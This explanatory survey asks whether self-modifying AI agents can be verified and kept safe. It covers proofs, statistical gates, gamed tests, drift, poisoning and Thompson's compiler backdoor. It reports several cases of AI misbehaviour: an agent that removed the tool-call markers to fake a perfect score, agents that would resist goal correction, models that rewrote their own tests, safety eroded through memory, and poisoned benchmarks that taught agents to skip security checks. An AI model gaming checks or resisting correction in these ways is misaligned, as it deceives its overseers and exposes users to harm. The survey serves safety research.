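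A similar argument applies to a program's actions. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever writes outside a certain folder. To find out whether some program P ever finishes, an engineer could write a second program that simulates P in memory and, if P finishes, saves a file outside the folder. Checking the second program would therefore reveal whether P finishes. This would work for any given program, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

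An acceptance gate doesn't need to be a perfect checker, though. It can refuse every update that comes without a valid proof, even if that means refusing some safe ones. Many particular programs are easy to reason about, such as one with no command for writing files. Programmers can also write code to make the proof easier. Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine handles a limited number of events in its lifetime.

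### Why a program can't trust all its successor's proofs

A harder problem arises when the new version will act on proofs of its own. The discussion site LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes an agent that creates a similar or better version of itself, which creates another, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The first agent needs a reason to trust that the later ones will keep its goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in 2013, and it has become known as the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. The argument goes as follows:

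1. The current version takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms, T, that the action is safe.
2. Its successor will follow the same rule with the same axioms.
3. The current version can't work out in advance everything its successor will do. If it could, it would already be as capable as the successor, as MIRI's *New report* (2015), from an AI safety research institute, points out.
4. It therefore needs a general argument: the successor will act only when it has a proof that the action is safe, so the action will be safe.
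5. For this argument, T must prove "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action the successor might take.
6. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that sentence only for actions that T already proves are safe.

In symbols, with □φ meaning "T proves φ", Löb's theorem is:

if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ

If T gave the assurance in step 5 for every action, it would also prove every action safe, including deleting all the owner's files. So reliable axioms can't give that assurance for every action.

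The successor's proofs may still be correct, and the current version can check any particular proof it receives and accept the result. The obstacle arises only when it has to approve proofs it hasn't seen. A Gödel machine doesn't need to trust unseen proofs to prove that it's worth making a subroutine twice as fast with the same output. It may need to if a rewrite is valuable mainly because of what the new version will later prove.

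One way around this problem is to give each successor weaker axioms. T₁ consists of the axioms T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A program with T₅ can trust a successor with T₄, but after five generations the program has only T₀ and can't approve another in this way. Each version can also prove less than the one before, even though the aim is self-improvement.

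Another approach is for the program to reason with probabilities instead of proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch proofs that certain agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves. One of these agents chooses its response to every possible situation in a single calculation, which Demski and colleagues consider infeasible for a powerful agent.

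A more realistic agent decides one situation at a time, but then its decisions can work against each other. Suppose an agent presses a button twice and can't remember the first press when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability it assigns to its other press being green, pressing green is worth $10*p* on average and pressing red is worth $5(1 − *p*). It will press red whenever *p* is below one third, even though pressing green twice would earn more. Demski and colleagues have to assume that the agent faces no such problems. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and say that the result is still not very satisfying.

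A third option is to send each new proof to a checker that no version can change. No version then has to approve proofs it hasn't seen, but every protected action has to wait for a proof, and the software can't improve the checker. This is the most practical option when the property to be proved is simple. Using it for everything an agent does would be much harder, and MIRI considered it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs.

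### Would an agent keep its goals?

Even a perfect proof system needs a formal statement of what counts as better, and nobody has one for most useful software. For example, users want a web shop to be convenient and fair, but nobody can reduce these wishes to a formula without leaving something out. If the formula is wrong, self-improvement will make the software better at achieving the wrong goal.

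*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) sets this problem aside by assuming that the agent starts with the right formula. It then studies whether an agent that could change the formula would leave it alone.

In their example, an agent gets rewards for playing chess through a text interface. It discovers a command that changes its goal so that every situation earns the maximum score of 1. Suppose each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the step before, so a steady score of *r* per step totals *r*/(1 − 0.9) = 10*r*. The agent plays well with its original goal and scores 0.5 per step, but with the new goal it would play carelessly and score only 0.1 by the original standard. The table shows how three kinds of agent would value the choice.

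| Agent | How it values the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its current goal, assuming that its behaviour won't change | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its current goal, allowing for how its behaviour will change | 5 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that, for a hedonistic agent, replacing its goal with one that always gives the maximum score is an optimal choice. In the worst case, the agent would then act only to stay in operation. They also prove that an ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in itself. It may therefore damage itself by accident.

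A realistic agent that starts with an optimal way of acting makes only harmless changes, so every later version serves the original goal equally well. If a new version would do worse in some situation that could arise, choosing it would have a lower value now than staying unchanged. An optimal agent therefore wouldn't choose it, and the same reasoning applies at each later step.

The result assumes what Everitt and colleagues call modification-independence, which means that changes to the agent's code or goals can affect its score and what it expects to observe only by changing how it behaves. This would fail if, for example, customers read the new code and left because of it. The agent must also know how each change will affect its behaviour. Current coding agents are far from knowing this, since the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits broke nearly as many tasks as they repaired. The theorem is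 therefore more useful for identifying what a safe agent would have to predict than for showing that any existing agent is safe.

Keeping the original goal can also be harmful. If the designers got the goal wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The agent may also modify itself to stop learning or exploring, if learning could change its goal or exploring would lower its expected score. And it may keep its goal but make the chess program report false wins, a kind of tampering the theorem doesn't cover.

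Changes that help an agent learn can also make it harder to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) reports that when an agent can change the range of models it learns with, general guarantees of learning hold only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of every model it could reach. Without that limit, the agent may fit all the corrections it has received and still draw the wrong lesson from them, much as Flash Fill could find many rules that fitted one address.

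### What people have proved

It is much easier to prove that a program follows a particular rule. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, a program comes with a proof that it is safe, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. The sender has to find the proof, which may take a long search.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies this idea to each action an agent takes. In its example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip under a contract. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Before each action, a program called the Airlock works out what the agent must prove, then checks the agent's proof.

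The agent first books a hotel for €900. If it then tried to make another booking for up to €1,200, the total could reach €2,100, so no valid proof would exist and the Airlock would block the booking. The Airlock also stops the agent from sending the passport to an address in a fraudulent email. It doesn't have to recognise the fraud, because the address isn't on the approved list.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent works, so an owner could let the agent rewrite itself completely, as long as it can't bypass the Airlock. But the owner still has to trust the Airlock's software and its descriptions of what each tool does. If the booking tool charges a fee that its description leaves out, the family could spend more than €2,000 despite a valid proof.

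Proofs can also cover programs that change their own instructions while they run. Ordinary proofs assume that a program's instructions stay the same. In 2007 Cai and colleagues dealt with this by treating instructions like any other data in memory, so a proof can state which instructions are in place at each point. According to *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (2019), their method required people to write the program's invariants by hand.

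*Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) describes a similar treatment of real machine code. A proof in this system states what must be true before the code runs, what will be true afterwards, and which parts of the computer's state may change. If those parts don't include the memory that holds the instructions, the proof also shows that the code hasn't permanently rewritten itself. These methods work best when the program already determines how its instructions will change. A coding agent gets its next version from a language model, so nobody can write the proof until the new code exists.

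*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, which lets those programs change how it works. The system checks each change when it arrives. Each change needs a proof that everything that worked in the original interpreter still gives the same result. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that can also express mathematical proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program that people have to trust, checks every step.

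One accepted change gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) becomes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, while (+ 1 2) is still 3. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result. Requiring new versions to keep existing results is a good way to prevent regressions, but it would also block some repairs. If the original program calculated a tax wrongly, a new version could not correct it.

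*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon, written in Lean, that limits what an agent may do, however much the agent extends it. An agent can write new tools, but each tool must declare the permissions it needs and can't have any that the agent lacks. The paper also proves that a new agent starts with no more permissions than the agent that created it, and that the original agent's permissions limit those of all its descendants. The proof doesn't depend on predicting what the descendants will do or on trusting their reasoning, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise.

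### Two claims about one update

Suppose an agent updates the part of itself that saves files. Its owner wants to know whether the new version ever writes outside a certain folder and whether it serves users better.

The claim "never writes outside this folder" is easy to state formally: for every input, every file the program writes is inside the folder. L3M (Eisenach and colleagues) comes close to proving this by proving that the text of a file path can't lead out of the agent's permitted folders. The proof doesn't cover symbolic links, which look like files inside the folder but point somewhere else, so the harness checks for these while it runs. The claim therefore depends partly on a proof, partly on ordinary code, and partly on the operating system working as expected. Even with a complete proof, the new version could delete everything inside the folder or do nothing.

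The claim about users is that the average gain on later tasks, ΔJ, is above zero. To prove it, the owner would need a formula for how well each task went, a full description of future tasks, and an accurate model of how people will respond. Such a proof is possible for Lehman's S-type programs. For example, a new sorting routine is better if it always gives the same results in fewer steps. The owner has no such description for most software that people use.

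A contract can cover matters of judgement only by naming a judge. In the travel example, both sides agree on a language model and a prompt to rate the hotels, and they accept its rating as the truth. The proof then shows that the model rated the hotel at least 7, but not that the family will like it. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing an agreement can't fix terms that are wrong.

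A checker that can verify each answer may still be unable to prove that an update helps. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write Lean proofs of mathematical statements. The agents could rewrite their working steps, instructions and tools, but a fixed program outside their control used Lean to decide whether each proof was correct. This program ignored the agents' own reports of success, rejected the Lean commands that leave a gap in a proof, and stopped agents from substituting an easier statement.

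Over 15 generations, the agents went from solving 12.7% of 244 held-out problems to solving 45.1%. The most useful changes were simple. Agents learned to use Lean's error messages to repair a failed proof, and to check that a theorem existed before citing it.

In this experiment, the training problems got harder as the agents improved. A second run kept the problems fixed, and its best agent reached 32.0%. Harder problems may have helped, but Li and colleagues ran each method only once. They also tested nine agents from the first run on the held-out problems and only two from the second, which gave the first run more chances of a high score.

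Lean guaranteed that the accepted proofs were correct, but not that the next agent would find more of them. An agent from the ninth generation solved 11.9% of the held-out problems, slightly fewer than the original agent. The system still used scores to choose which agents to build on, so an update could make an agent worse even though every proof it got credit for was correct.

### Has AI made proofs cheap?

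The amount of work needed to write proofs by hand has long been a reason not to prove software correct. Ciliberto and colleagues write that AI is removing this work, and Amin argues that proving changes is becoming practical because language models can propose a change and its proof together. Neither paper compares the work needed to prove ordinary software with and without AI, so it is unclear how much work AI saves.

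The best evidence that AI can find proofs comes from mathematics. Li and colleagues report that Goedel-Architect, an agent that follows steps designed by people, solves 99.2% of the test problems they used. It runs on a different language model from their own agents, so the comparison isn't exact. Each problem comes with a precise statement to prove, but in a software project somebody has to write that statement and describe the libraries, hardware and outside services that the program relies on. The machine-code system described above needed about 10,000 lines of code for its logic and basic proof tools.

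AI can help with all of this work, but a mistake in the statement is harder to catch than a mistake in the proof, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. If the same agent writes both, a person still needs to check that the statement captures what the owner wants.

Self-evolving software may need a new proof each time its code changes. In L3M, a change that breaks a proved property doesn't build, so the agent has to repair the code or the proof before anyone can use the new version. Eisenach and colleagues keep this work manageable by proving properties of the central checks, such as the limits on files and permissions, and letting the rest of the agent change without proofs. This is probably the least laborious use of proof for now, since the checks are small and seldom need to change.

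## How much can testing show about a changed program?

A proof can establish that an update obeys a rule, but to find out whether it helps users, the owner usually has to run it. Deciding whether to accept the update is then a statistical problem, which gets harder when the software produces many candidates and keeps the ones that score well, because some of those were only lucky. The tests may also measure the wrong thing, and then running more of them won't help.

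### The best of many scores

Suppose an agent produces 80 new versions of itself and none of the edits makes any difference, so every version has a true success rate of 40%. The owner scores each version on 60 tasks, drawn independently each time. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true rate, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) = 0.063

or 6.3 points. About two thirds of the versions will score between 34% and 46%. But the highest of 80 such scores is on average about 2.4 standard errors above the true rate, so the best version will appear to solve about 55% of tasks. The owner sees a gain of 15 points that doesn't exist. This is selection error.

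Most systems test every version on the same tasks, which makes the scores vary less. Suppose the agent always solves 15 of the 60 tasks, never solves 27, and solves the other 18 half the time. Only those 18 results can change from run to run, so the standard error falls to 3.5 points and the best of 80 versions will appear to solve about 48%.

The smaller spread can give false confidence. The 60 tasks may happen to be easier or harder for this agent than its future work, and repeating them can't correct for that. If the owner drew them at random from a large collection with the same mix of difficulty as the future work, the choice of tasks adds a standard error of about 5.2 points. An edit such as a note about where one project keeps its files may also help only with these tasks.

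Held-out tasks help with both problems. If the owner runs the winning version once on 60 new tasks, its expected score is 40% again, because the luck in its earlier score doesn't carry over. Zhou and colleagues recommend separate tasks for constructing updates, selecting among them and measuring the final result. For example, *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) used 60 programming tasks to evolve an agent and measured the result on 166 others that had played no part in modifying or selecting it.

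Held-out tasks no longer give an independent test once their results influence which version is chosen. If the winning version scores poorly and the owner tries the runner-up on the same tasks, selection error starts to return. A random split may also not separate the tasks enough, since two tasks from one project can share files and tests. Zhou and colleagues therefore prefer to split tasks by project, date or type of fault.

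### What an average hides

Zhou and colleagues also recommend reporting two rates for each update. The acquisition rate, *G*, is the share of tasks on which the new version scores higher than the old one, and the regression rate, *R*, is the share on which it scores lower. When each task is simply passed or failed, the average gain is

ΔJ = *G* − *R*

Suppose the old version of a program solves 60 of 100 test tasks, and two candidate replacements each solve 63. The first solves three new tasks and still solves the original 60. The second solves 20 new tasks but fails 17 that the old version solved. Despite having the same score as the first, the second could seriously harm a web shop if those 17 tasks include every refund.

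Some apparent regressions are due to chance. If the agent with 18 unreliable tasks is run twice unchanged, the second run will on average solve 4.5 tasks that the first failed and fail 4.5 that the first solved. An owner therefore has to run the old version more than once to find out how many tasks it usually loses by chance.

Testing both versions under exactly the same conditions helps. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits its own weights at night. The edited copy and the previous night's version attempt the same tasks with the same random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. The system treats any difference within two standard errors as noise. This rule is sensible for one comparison, but a useless edit will still pass as an improvement about 2.3% of the time, or nearly two times in 80 on average.

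### A budget for mistakes

The statistical Gödel machine limits the chance of ever accepting an update that brings no improvement. The owner sets a total risk, such as 5%, and every confirmation test uses up part of it, whether or not the candidate passes. Wu and colleagues give several ways to divide the budget. One allows test number *k* a risk of

αₖ = 0.05 / (*k*(*k* + 1))

The first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting a candidate, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42% and the tenth 0.045%. These risks never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow. If every test had a 5% risk instead, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of 40 useless candidates would pass. The test described in *PACE* (2026) limits the risk of each decision but not of the whole run, so the risks can still add up.

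The guarantee holds only if the system freezes the candidate before the confirmation test begins and then collects new evidence. The scoring method and the mix of tasks must stay the same throughout, and the software must not be able to edit the test or restart the count.

Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that recognises images. In each round, they trained three variants of the current version and picked the one that did best on a set of development images. They then compared the winner with the current version on 25,000 images drawn at random from a separate pool. The first winner was right on 3,941 images that the current version got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the current version got right. This gain of 11.9 percentage points passed the gate.

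The second winner had been 0.43 points better on the development images. On the new images, it corrected 401 of the old version's errors but made 405 new ones, so the gate kept the old version. The apparent gain may have been a small selection error. The two tests had used 3.3 points of the 5% budget.

The extra caution requires much more testing. In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each, a program tried different settings for a numerical calculation. When it accepted changes after a quick check on eight tasks, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that brought no improvement. With the error budget, none did, but testing took 8.9 times as many evaluations and the final success rate rose only from 75.8% to 77.7%. An ordinary test with a 5% risk for each candidate also let no such changes through, and it took slightly fewer evaluations.

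In four other simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with a mistake from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. But nearly all the mistakes it prevented involved accepting updates that had no effect, and the software ended up slightly worse because the gate also rejected more of the useful updates. A lifetime guarantee therefore seems worthwhile mainly where one bad update could do serious harm.

The gate also gets stricter over time. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, a real improvement had a 28.7% chance of passing a test with a 5% risk, but only a 4.6% chance at the lower risk allowed for the tenth test. They also prove that if the strength of the evidence from each test has a fixed limit, the expected number of accepted updates is finite, even over unlimited time. The software will eventually stop changing unless its owner collects stronger evidence or gives up the original guarantee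 by starting a new budget.

### When the software can change how it learns

An update can also change how the software learns. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies when we can still expect what such software learns to hold for new cases. Standard learning theory guarantees that, with enough examples, a learner's error on new cases from the same source will probably be close to the lowest it could achieve. This guarantee depends on the learner's capacity, which is roughly the number of examples it could fit no matter how they were labeled.

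They give the example of a program that learns to sort points on a line into two classes with a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 can separate any two points, but separating a middle point from the points on either side takes degree 2. In general, a polynomial of degree *d* can fit any labelling of *d* + 1 points, so one of degree 9 can fit ten examples perfectly even if someone labelled them by tossing a coin. A perfect fit is then no evidence that the program will classify an eleventh point correctly.

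Now suppose the program may raise the degree whenever doing so improves its score on the examples it has. If the degree can rise without limit, no fixed number of examples is enough for the guarantee. Wang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on capacity preserves the guarantee only if it covers all the versions the software could reach, taken together. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because a program that can choose freely among thousands of simple versions may be as able to fit chance patterns in the examples as one complicated version.

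This result concerns a guarantee that covers every possible source of data. Software without the guarantee may still learn well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better than this kind of theory predicts.

Their remedy is a gate with two conditions. A candidate must stay within a capacity limit, *K*, set in advance. It must also reduce the error on *n* separate validation examples by at least 2ε plus a chosen margin, where

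ε ≈ √((*K* + ln(1/δ)) / *n*)

and δ is the accepted risk of a misleading sample. Ignoring a constant factor, a limit of 22, a risk of 5% and 10,000 examples give an ε of 0.05. The new version would then have to beat the old one by more than ten points. In return, the owner can use the same examples for every update, because the calculation already covers every version within the limit.

This isn't yet a practical gate for a coding agent. Wang and colleagues leave open how to calculate a reliable limit when software can change several parts of itself at once. The guarantee also fails if the software can weaken the gate.

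### High scores for the wrong reasons

All these calculations depend on the score measuring what the owner wants. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues wanted agents to stop inventing tool use, such as claiming to have run tests that they never ran. The harness added markers to the record of each real tool call, and the scoring program used them to detect invented calls. One agent removed the markers, against its instructions. It got a perfect score because the scoring program could no longer detect invented calls, but the agent hadn't solved the problem. Other systems have altered their own evaluation.

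Tests can be just as misleading when nobody tampers with them. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Guo, Cao and colleagues had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a model could rewrite both its program and the tests for judging it. The researchers measured how well the programs actually played in games the model couldn't see, where the controls sometimes repeated the previous move.

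In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on its own tests, but 15 of the programs did worse than random play. GPT-5.5's programs got full marks on their own tests in all five games, though its Pong program lost by the maximum score. The unreliable controls may explain some of the gap, since the models' own tests may not have covered them.

The programs also lost abilities without failing their own tests. In one run, a program for the game Breakout reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its pass rate stayed near 100%. Letting the models change their tests only to make them stricter didn't solve the problem, and four of six models did worse on Breakout under that rule. A model can write demanding tests for situations that rarely come up.

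A test can also miss a large loss when it seldom uses the part that broke. *SEIS* (2026) describes agents that rewrite the software that runs a language model. One rewritten program left out about 39% of the model's output vocabulary, the pieces of text from which it builds its answers. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell by only 1.36 points, presumably because the answers seldom needed the missing pieces. Inspecting the code revealed the omission.

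Security faults are especially easy to miss because attackers look for things a program should refuse to do, and ordinary tests check that it does what it should. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Bai and colleagues examined 1,030 repair attempts by AI agents. In 170 of them (16.5%), the repair passed the available functional checks but left out a protection, fixed the fault inadequately or introduced a new one. Reviews by language models did not reliably catch these cases.

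A follow-up paper by Bai, Waseem and colleagues, *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026), gives the example of an agent that chose a form of encryption called ECB. ECB turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, so an attacker can see patterns. A test that encrypts a message and decrypts it again would still pass. *SecProbe* (2026) describes another common failure, in which an agent closes one route to a fault but leaves another open.

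The follow-up confirmed such faults in 95 of 3,684 attempts, or 2.6%. This doesn't show that agents have become safer, because the two studies used different sets of agents and people reviewed only the repairs that automatic checks had flagged. In 73 of the 95 cases, the agent had left in place dangerous code that was already in the file. If a self-evolving agent counts such a repair as a success, it may save the method and use it again.

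### A test the software can't change

Guo and colleagues also tested a gate outside the agent's control. It compares each candidate with the current version in hidden games, separate from those used for the final measurement. The agent learns only whether the gate accepted its candidate. On Breakout, the final score rose for all six models, in one case from 7.9 to 30.0. When the models could see the gate's scores, five did worse and none did better. With only three runs per model, the size of these effects is uncertain.

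Some of the benefit came from being able to keep the old version. In a smaller comparison that gave each method the same number of candidates, the average final score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with a gate that used the agent's own tests and kept the old version after a failure, and 15.4 with a gate that used the hidden games. The hidden-game gate can also be wrong. It once accepted a change that raised the gate's score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the real result fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

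This gate allows a small drop in the score, so that chance alone doesn't block an update. But small losses can add up if each version is compared only with the one before. If ten updates in a row each lower the score by 3%, the program keeps only 74% of its original score. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on medical software that studied this gradual decline under the name "bio-creep".

Comparing each new version with an unchanged copy of the original can reveal such a decline. The copy needs the same tasks, tools and number of attempts, because extra attempts can look like learning. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that on MemGUI-Bench, a benchmark for agents that use graphical interfaces, retries alone raised one agent's score by 14.9 points. Another agent, allowed three attempts, scored 20.0 points lower without its long-term memory,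 which is much better evidence that stored experience helped.

*More Rules, Longer Lists?* (2026) tests a frozen agent with no stored experience and adds a second useful comparison, an agent that simply rereads all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. If a more elaborate way of learning does no better than rereading, the added complexity isn't helping.

The system that runs the tests has to stay the same as well. In *GDPevo* (2026), a separate agent prepares the files, starts the tests and collects the scores. Its model, instructions and retry rules stay fixed across comparisons, because a weaker agent in this role could misplace a file and make a good candidate fail.

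### Tests that change with the program

An evaluator that the software can't edit can still change its tests over time. When a program starts doing something new, the old tests may never run the new code. Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems*, propose "scenario coevolution", in which a collection of test cases develops alongside the program. The two compete, with test cases developed to make the program fail and the program adapting to pass them. Both people and software can add cases at any stage. For a web shop, one round might add an order with two delivery addresses, and after the shop learns to handle it, the next might add a case in which half the order is cancelled.

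*SEIS* offers some practical evidence for changing tests. Its early tests timed one repeated request, so a rewritten program could pass them but hang when it received a series of different requests. After the tests included varied requests, the agent could see the fault and fix it. An early set of multiple-choice questions also did not test the code that produces longer answers, so later tests required the model to write longer answers.

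The tests may change to suit the program, as they did in the Atari experiment. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) limits this risk when repairing the programs that check agents' work in desktop applications. An agent first completes about 15 fairly easy tasks in each application. A language model and the checking program then judge the same recorded results separately. When they disagree and the checking program seems to be at fault, the system may rewrite that program but can't alter the task, the recording or the expected outcome.

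This method relies on the language model to find the checking program's mistakes. But Wei and colleagues found that their checking programs agreed with human judges more closely than a language model did, so some of the repairs could introduce errors. Having people review a sample of the disagreements would reduce that risk. An owner who changes the tests also has to run the old version of the program on the new tests, because a score may fall from 60% to 50% only because the new tests are harder.

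## Can what the software learns corrupt it?

Software can learn bad lessons even when its tests are kept out of its reach. In drift, a self-evolving agent may learn something harmful by accident, much as users' ratings probably helped make GPT-4o flatter people. In poisoning, somebody plants the harmful lesson, as some of Tay's users did on Twitter. Shutting out attackers doesn't prevent drift, so an owner has to deal with both. In many experiments on either problem, the damage occurs when the software turns a particular experience into a rule and applies it too widely.

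### Drift without an attacker

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" to mean self-evolution that causes unintended harm. They tested four parts of an agent that can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow (the order of its steps).

Shao and colleagues first looked at models that had trained on tasks they had created themselves, and all of them had become less safe by standard tests. When the researchers repeated the training for two models, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Another model, which had trained itself to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided fake websites. Safety can decline even when the training data contains nothing openly harmful, so reading the data may not reveal the problem, as with subliminal learning.

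Memory can have a similar effect without any change to the weights. A coding agent that initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code spent three rounds on ordinary programming tasks and wrote down general strategies. When given those strategies, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

To study tools that agents write and reuse, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. For example, an agent might write a tool for unpacking an archive, then reuse it on an archive that could overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models, the second task went wrong in 65.5% of cases on average. Some of these failures may be ordinary insecure programming, since an agent can write a flawed tool without having learned anything first.

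In the workflow test, a system searched for the steps that scored best on programming tasks. The workflow it chose makes three attempts and combines them into one answer. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though this workflow looks harmless. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed attempt, and more detailed answers to harmful requests are usually more harmful.

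### How a good lesson becomes a bad rule

Shao and colleagues also followed a customer service agent through 100 simulated rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. This was true of that customer, but a shop that followed it as a rule would lose money.

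*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) explains that agents save well-rated interactions and retrieve them when a new task looks similar. But two requests can look similar when only one justifies a refund, so an agent may grant a refund it shouldn't. Ratings won't correct this mistake, because customers who get an undeserved refund are usually pleased.

In a broader test, Shao and colleagues gave models hand-written memories of past successes in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In an average of 71.8% of cases, the models chose an action that had earned good feedback but harmed the user or the business, which they never did without the memories. The researchers designed the memories to tempt the models, so the test shows that memories can cause this behaviour but not how often they would in normal use.

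Even memories of harmless tasks can make an agent less cautious. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, and all of them carried out more harmful requests after learning only from harmless ones. On one set of web tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, so longer prompts did not cause the increase. They concluded that memories of completed tasks teach an agent how to finish a job but seldom when to refuse one. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer, but they then refused some harmless requests too.

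*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated personal assistant that learned from everyday requests. The researchers searched for safety tests that only agents that had evolved would fail, which largely explains why, in the final set of 720 tests, those agents failed 316 and matching agents that had not evolved failed none. Across all 3,435 attempts during the search, the evolved agents failed 32% and the others 24%. Even this gap may overstate the effect of evolving, since the search kept revising tests to widen it.

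In the final set, agents that had changed their tools or skills failed 56% of tests, compared with 39% for agents that had changed their standing instructions and 37% for those that had changed their memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only if the agent turned that option on. This design may have suited the first task, but it made every later use of the tool riskier.

An over-broad lesson can also make an agent less capable. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) describes agents that failed web tasks they could complete when they had no stored lessons, partly because the lessons assumed a different page layout.

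### Poisoning with correct answers

An attacker can exploit the same weakness without telling the agent anything false. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, gave agents unusual problems with correct solutions that don't work elsewhere, along with warnings about the consequences of solving them any other way. The agents turned these examples into general rules. Learning from normal experience had raised one GPT-4o agent's score on mathematics problems from 82.6% to 91.4%. With the poisoned experience, its score fell to 40.3%. Checking each example for errors would not have helped, because the examples were correct.

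A system that learns to defend itself has the same problem. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that identifies a real attack but learns too broad a rule from it, so it blocks legitimate work as well as the attack.

### Thompson's compiler

Poisoning is especially hard to remove when each version of a program helps to make the next. The classic example is a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into instructions a computer can run. The old version of a compiler usually translates the source code of the new one. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that a compiler can therefore pass on malicious code that no longer appears in its source code.

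He began with a harmless case. In the programming language C, "\v" stands for a character whose code number is 11. To teach this to a compiler, a programmer writes 11 into its source code and compiles it once. The resulting compiler translates "\v" to 11, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source code with "\v". Every later version will still produce 11, although the number is no longer in the source.

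Thompson then used the same trick to hide a backdoor. He added two pieces of code to the compiler. The first recognised the program that checks passwords at login and made it accept a secret password as well. The second recognised the compiler's own source code and put both pieces back in. After compiling this version once, he could delete both pieces from the source. Anyone who read the source code of the compiler or the login program would find nothing wrong, but the compiler would keep adding the backdoor to both. Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

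Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* later showed how to detect the attack. The owner compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, trusted compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is clean, the final program should match it exactly. This works because a compiler normally gives the same output for the same input. A language model may write different code each time, so an owner can't check a self-rewriting agent this way.

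### Benchmarks that teach a bad habit

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) tested whether a self-modifying agent could pass on harmful behavior as Thompson's compiler did. The attacker controlled only the benchmark that the agent used to improve itself, not the agent or its model. The benchmark rewarded programs that skipped a standard security check when connecting to a website. Without that check, a criminal may be able to impersonate the site. Roesner and Kohno then gave the evolved agents 10 ordinary tasks, three times each, that offered no reason to skip the check.

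With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its model, Hyperagents skipped the check in 30 of 30 solutions in both poisoned runs. After two runs on a clean version of the benchmark, it never skipped the check. After poisoning, the check was also missing from larger programs that only happened to need a web connection, such as one that installs software.

Robeyns and colleagues' Self-Improving Coding Agent also skipped the check in all 30 solutions after each of three poisoned runs. Three language models review every change proposed in the system, but they let through the change that skipped the check. In two of the runs, they explicitly supported skipping it everywhere because that raised the score. In the third, the agent that proposed the change called it a "security anti-pattern" and suggested limiting it, but the reviewers only asked for simpler wording.

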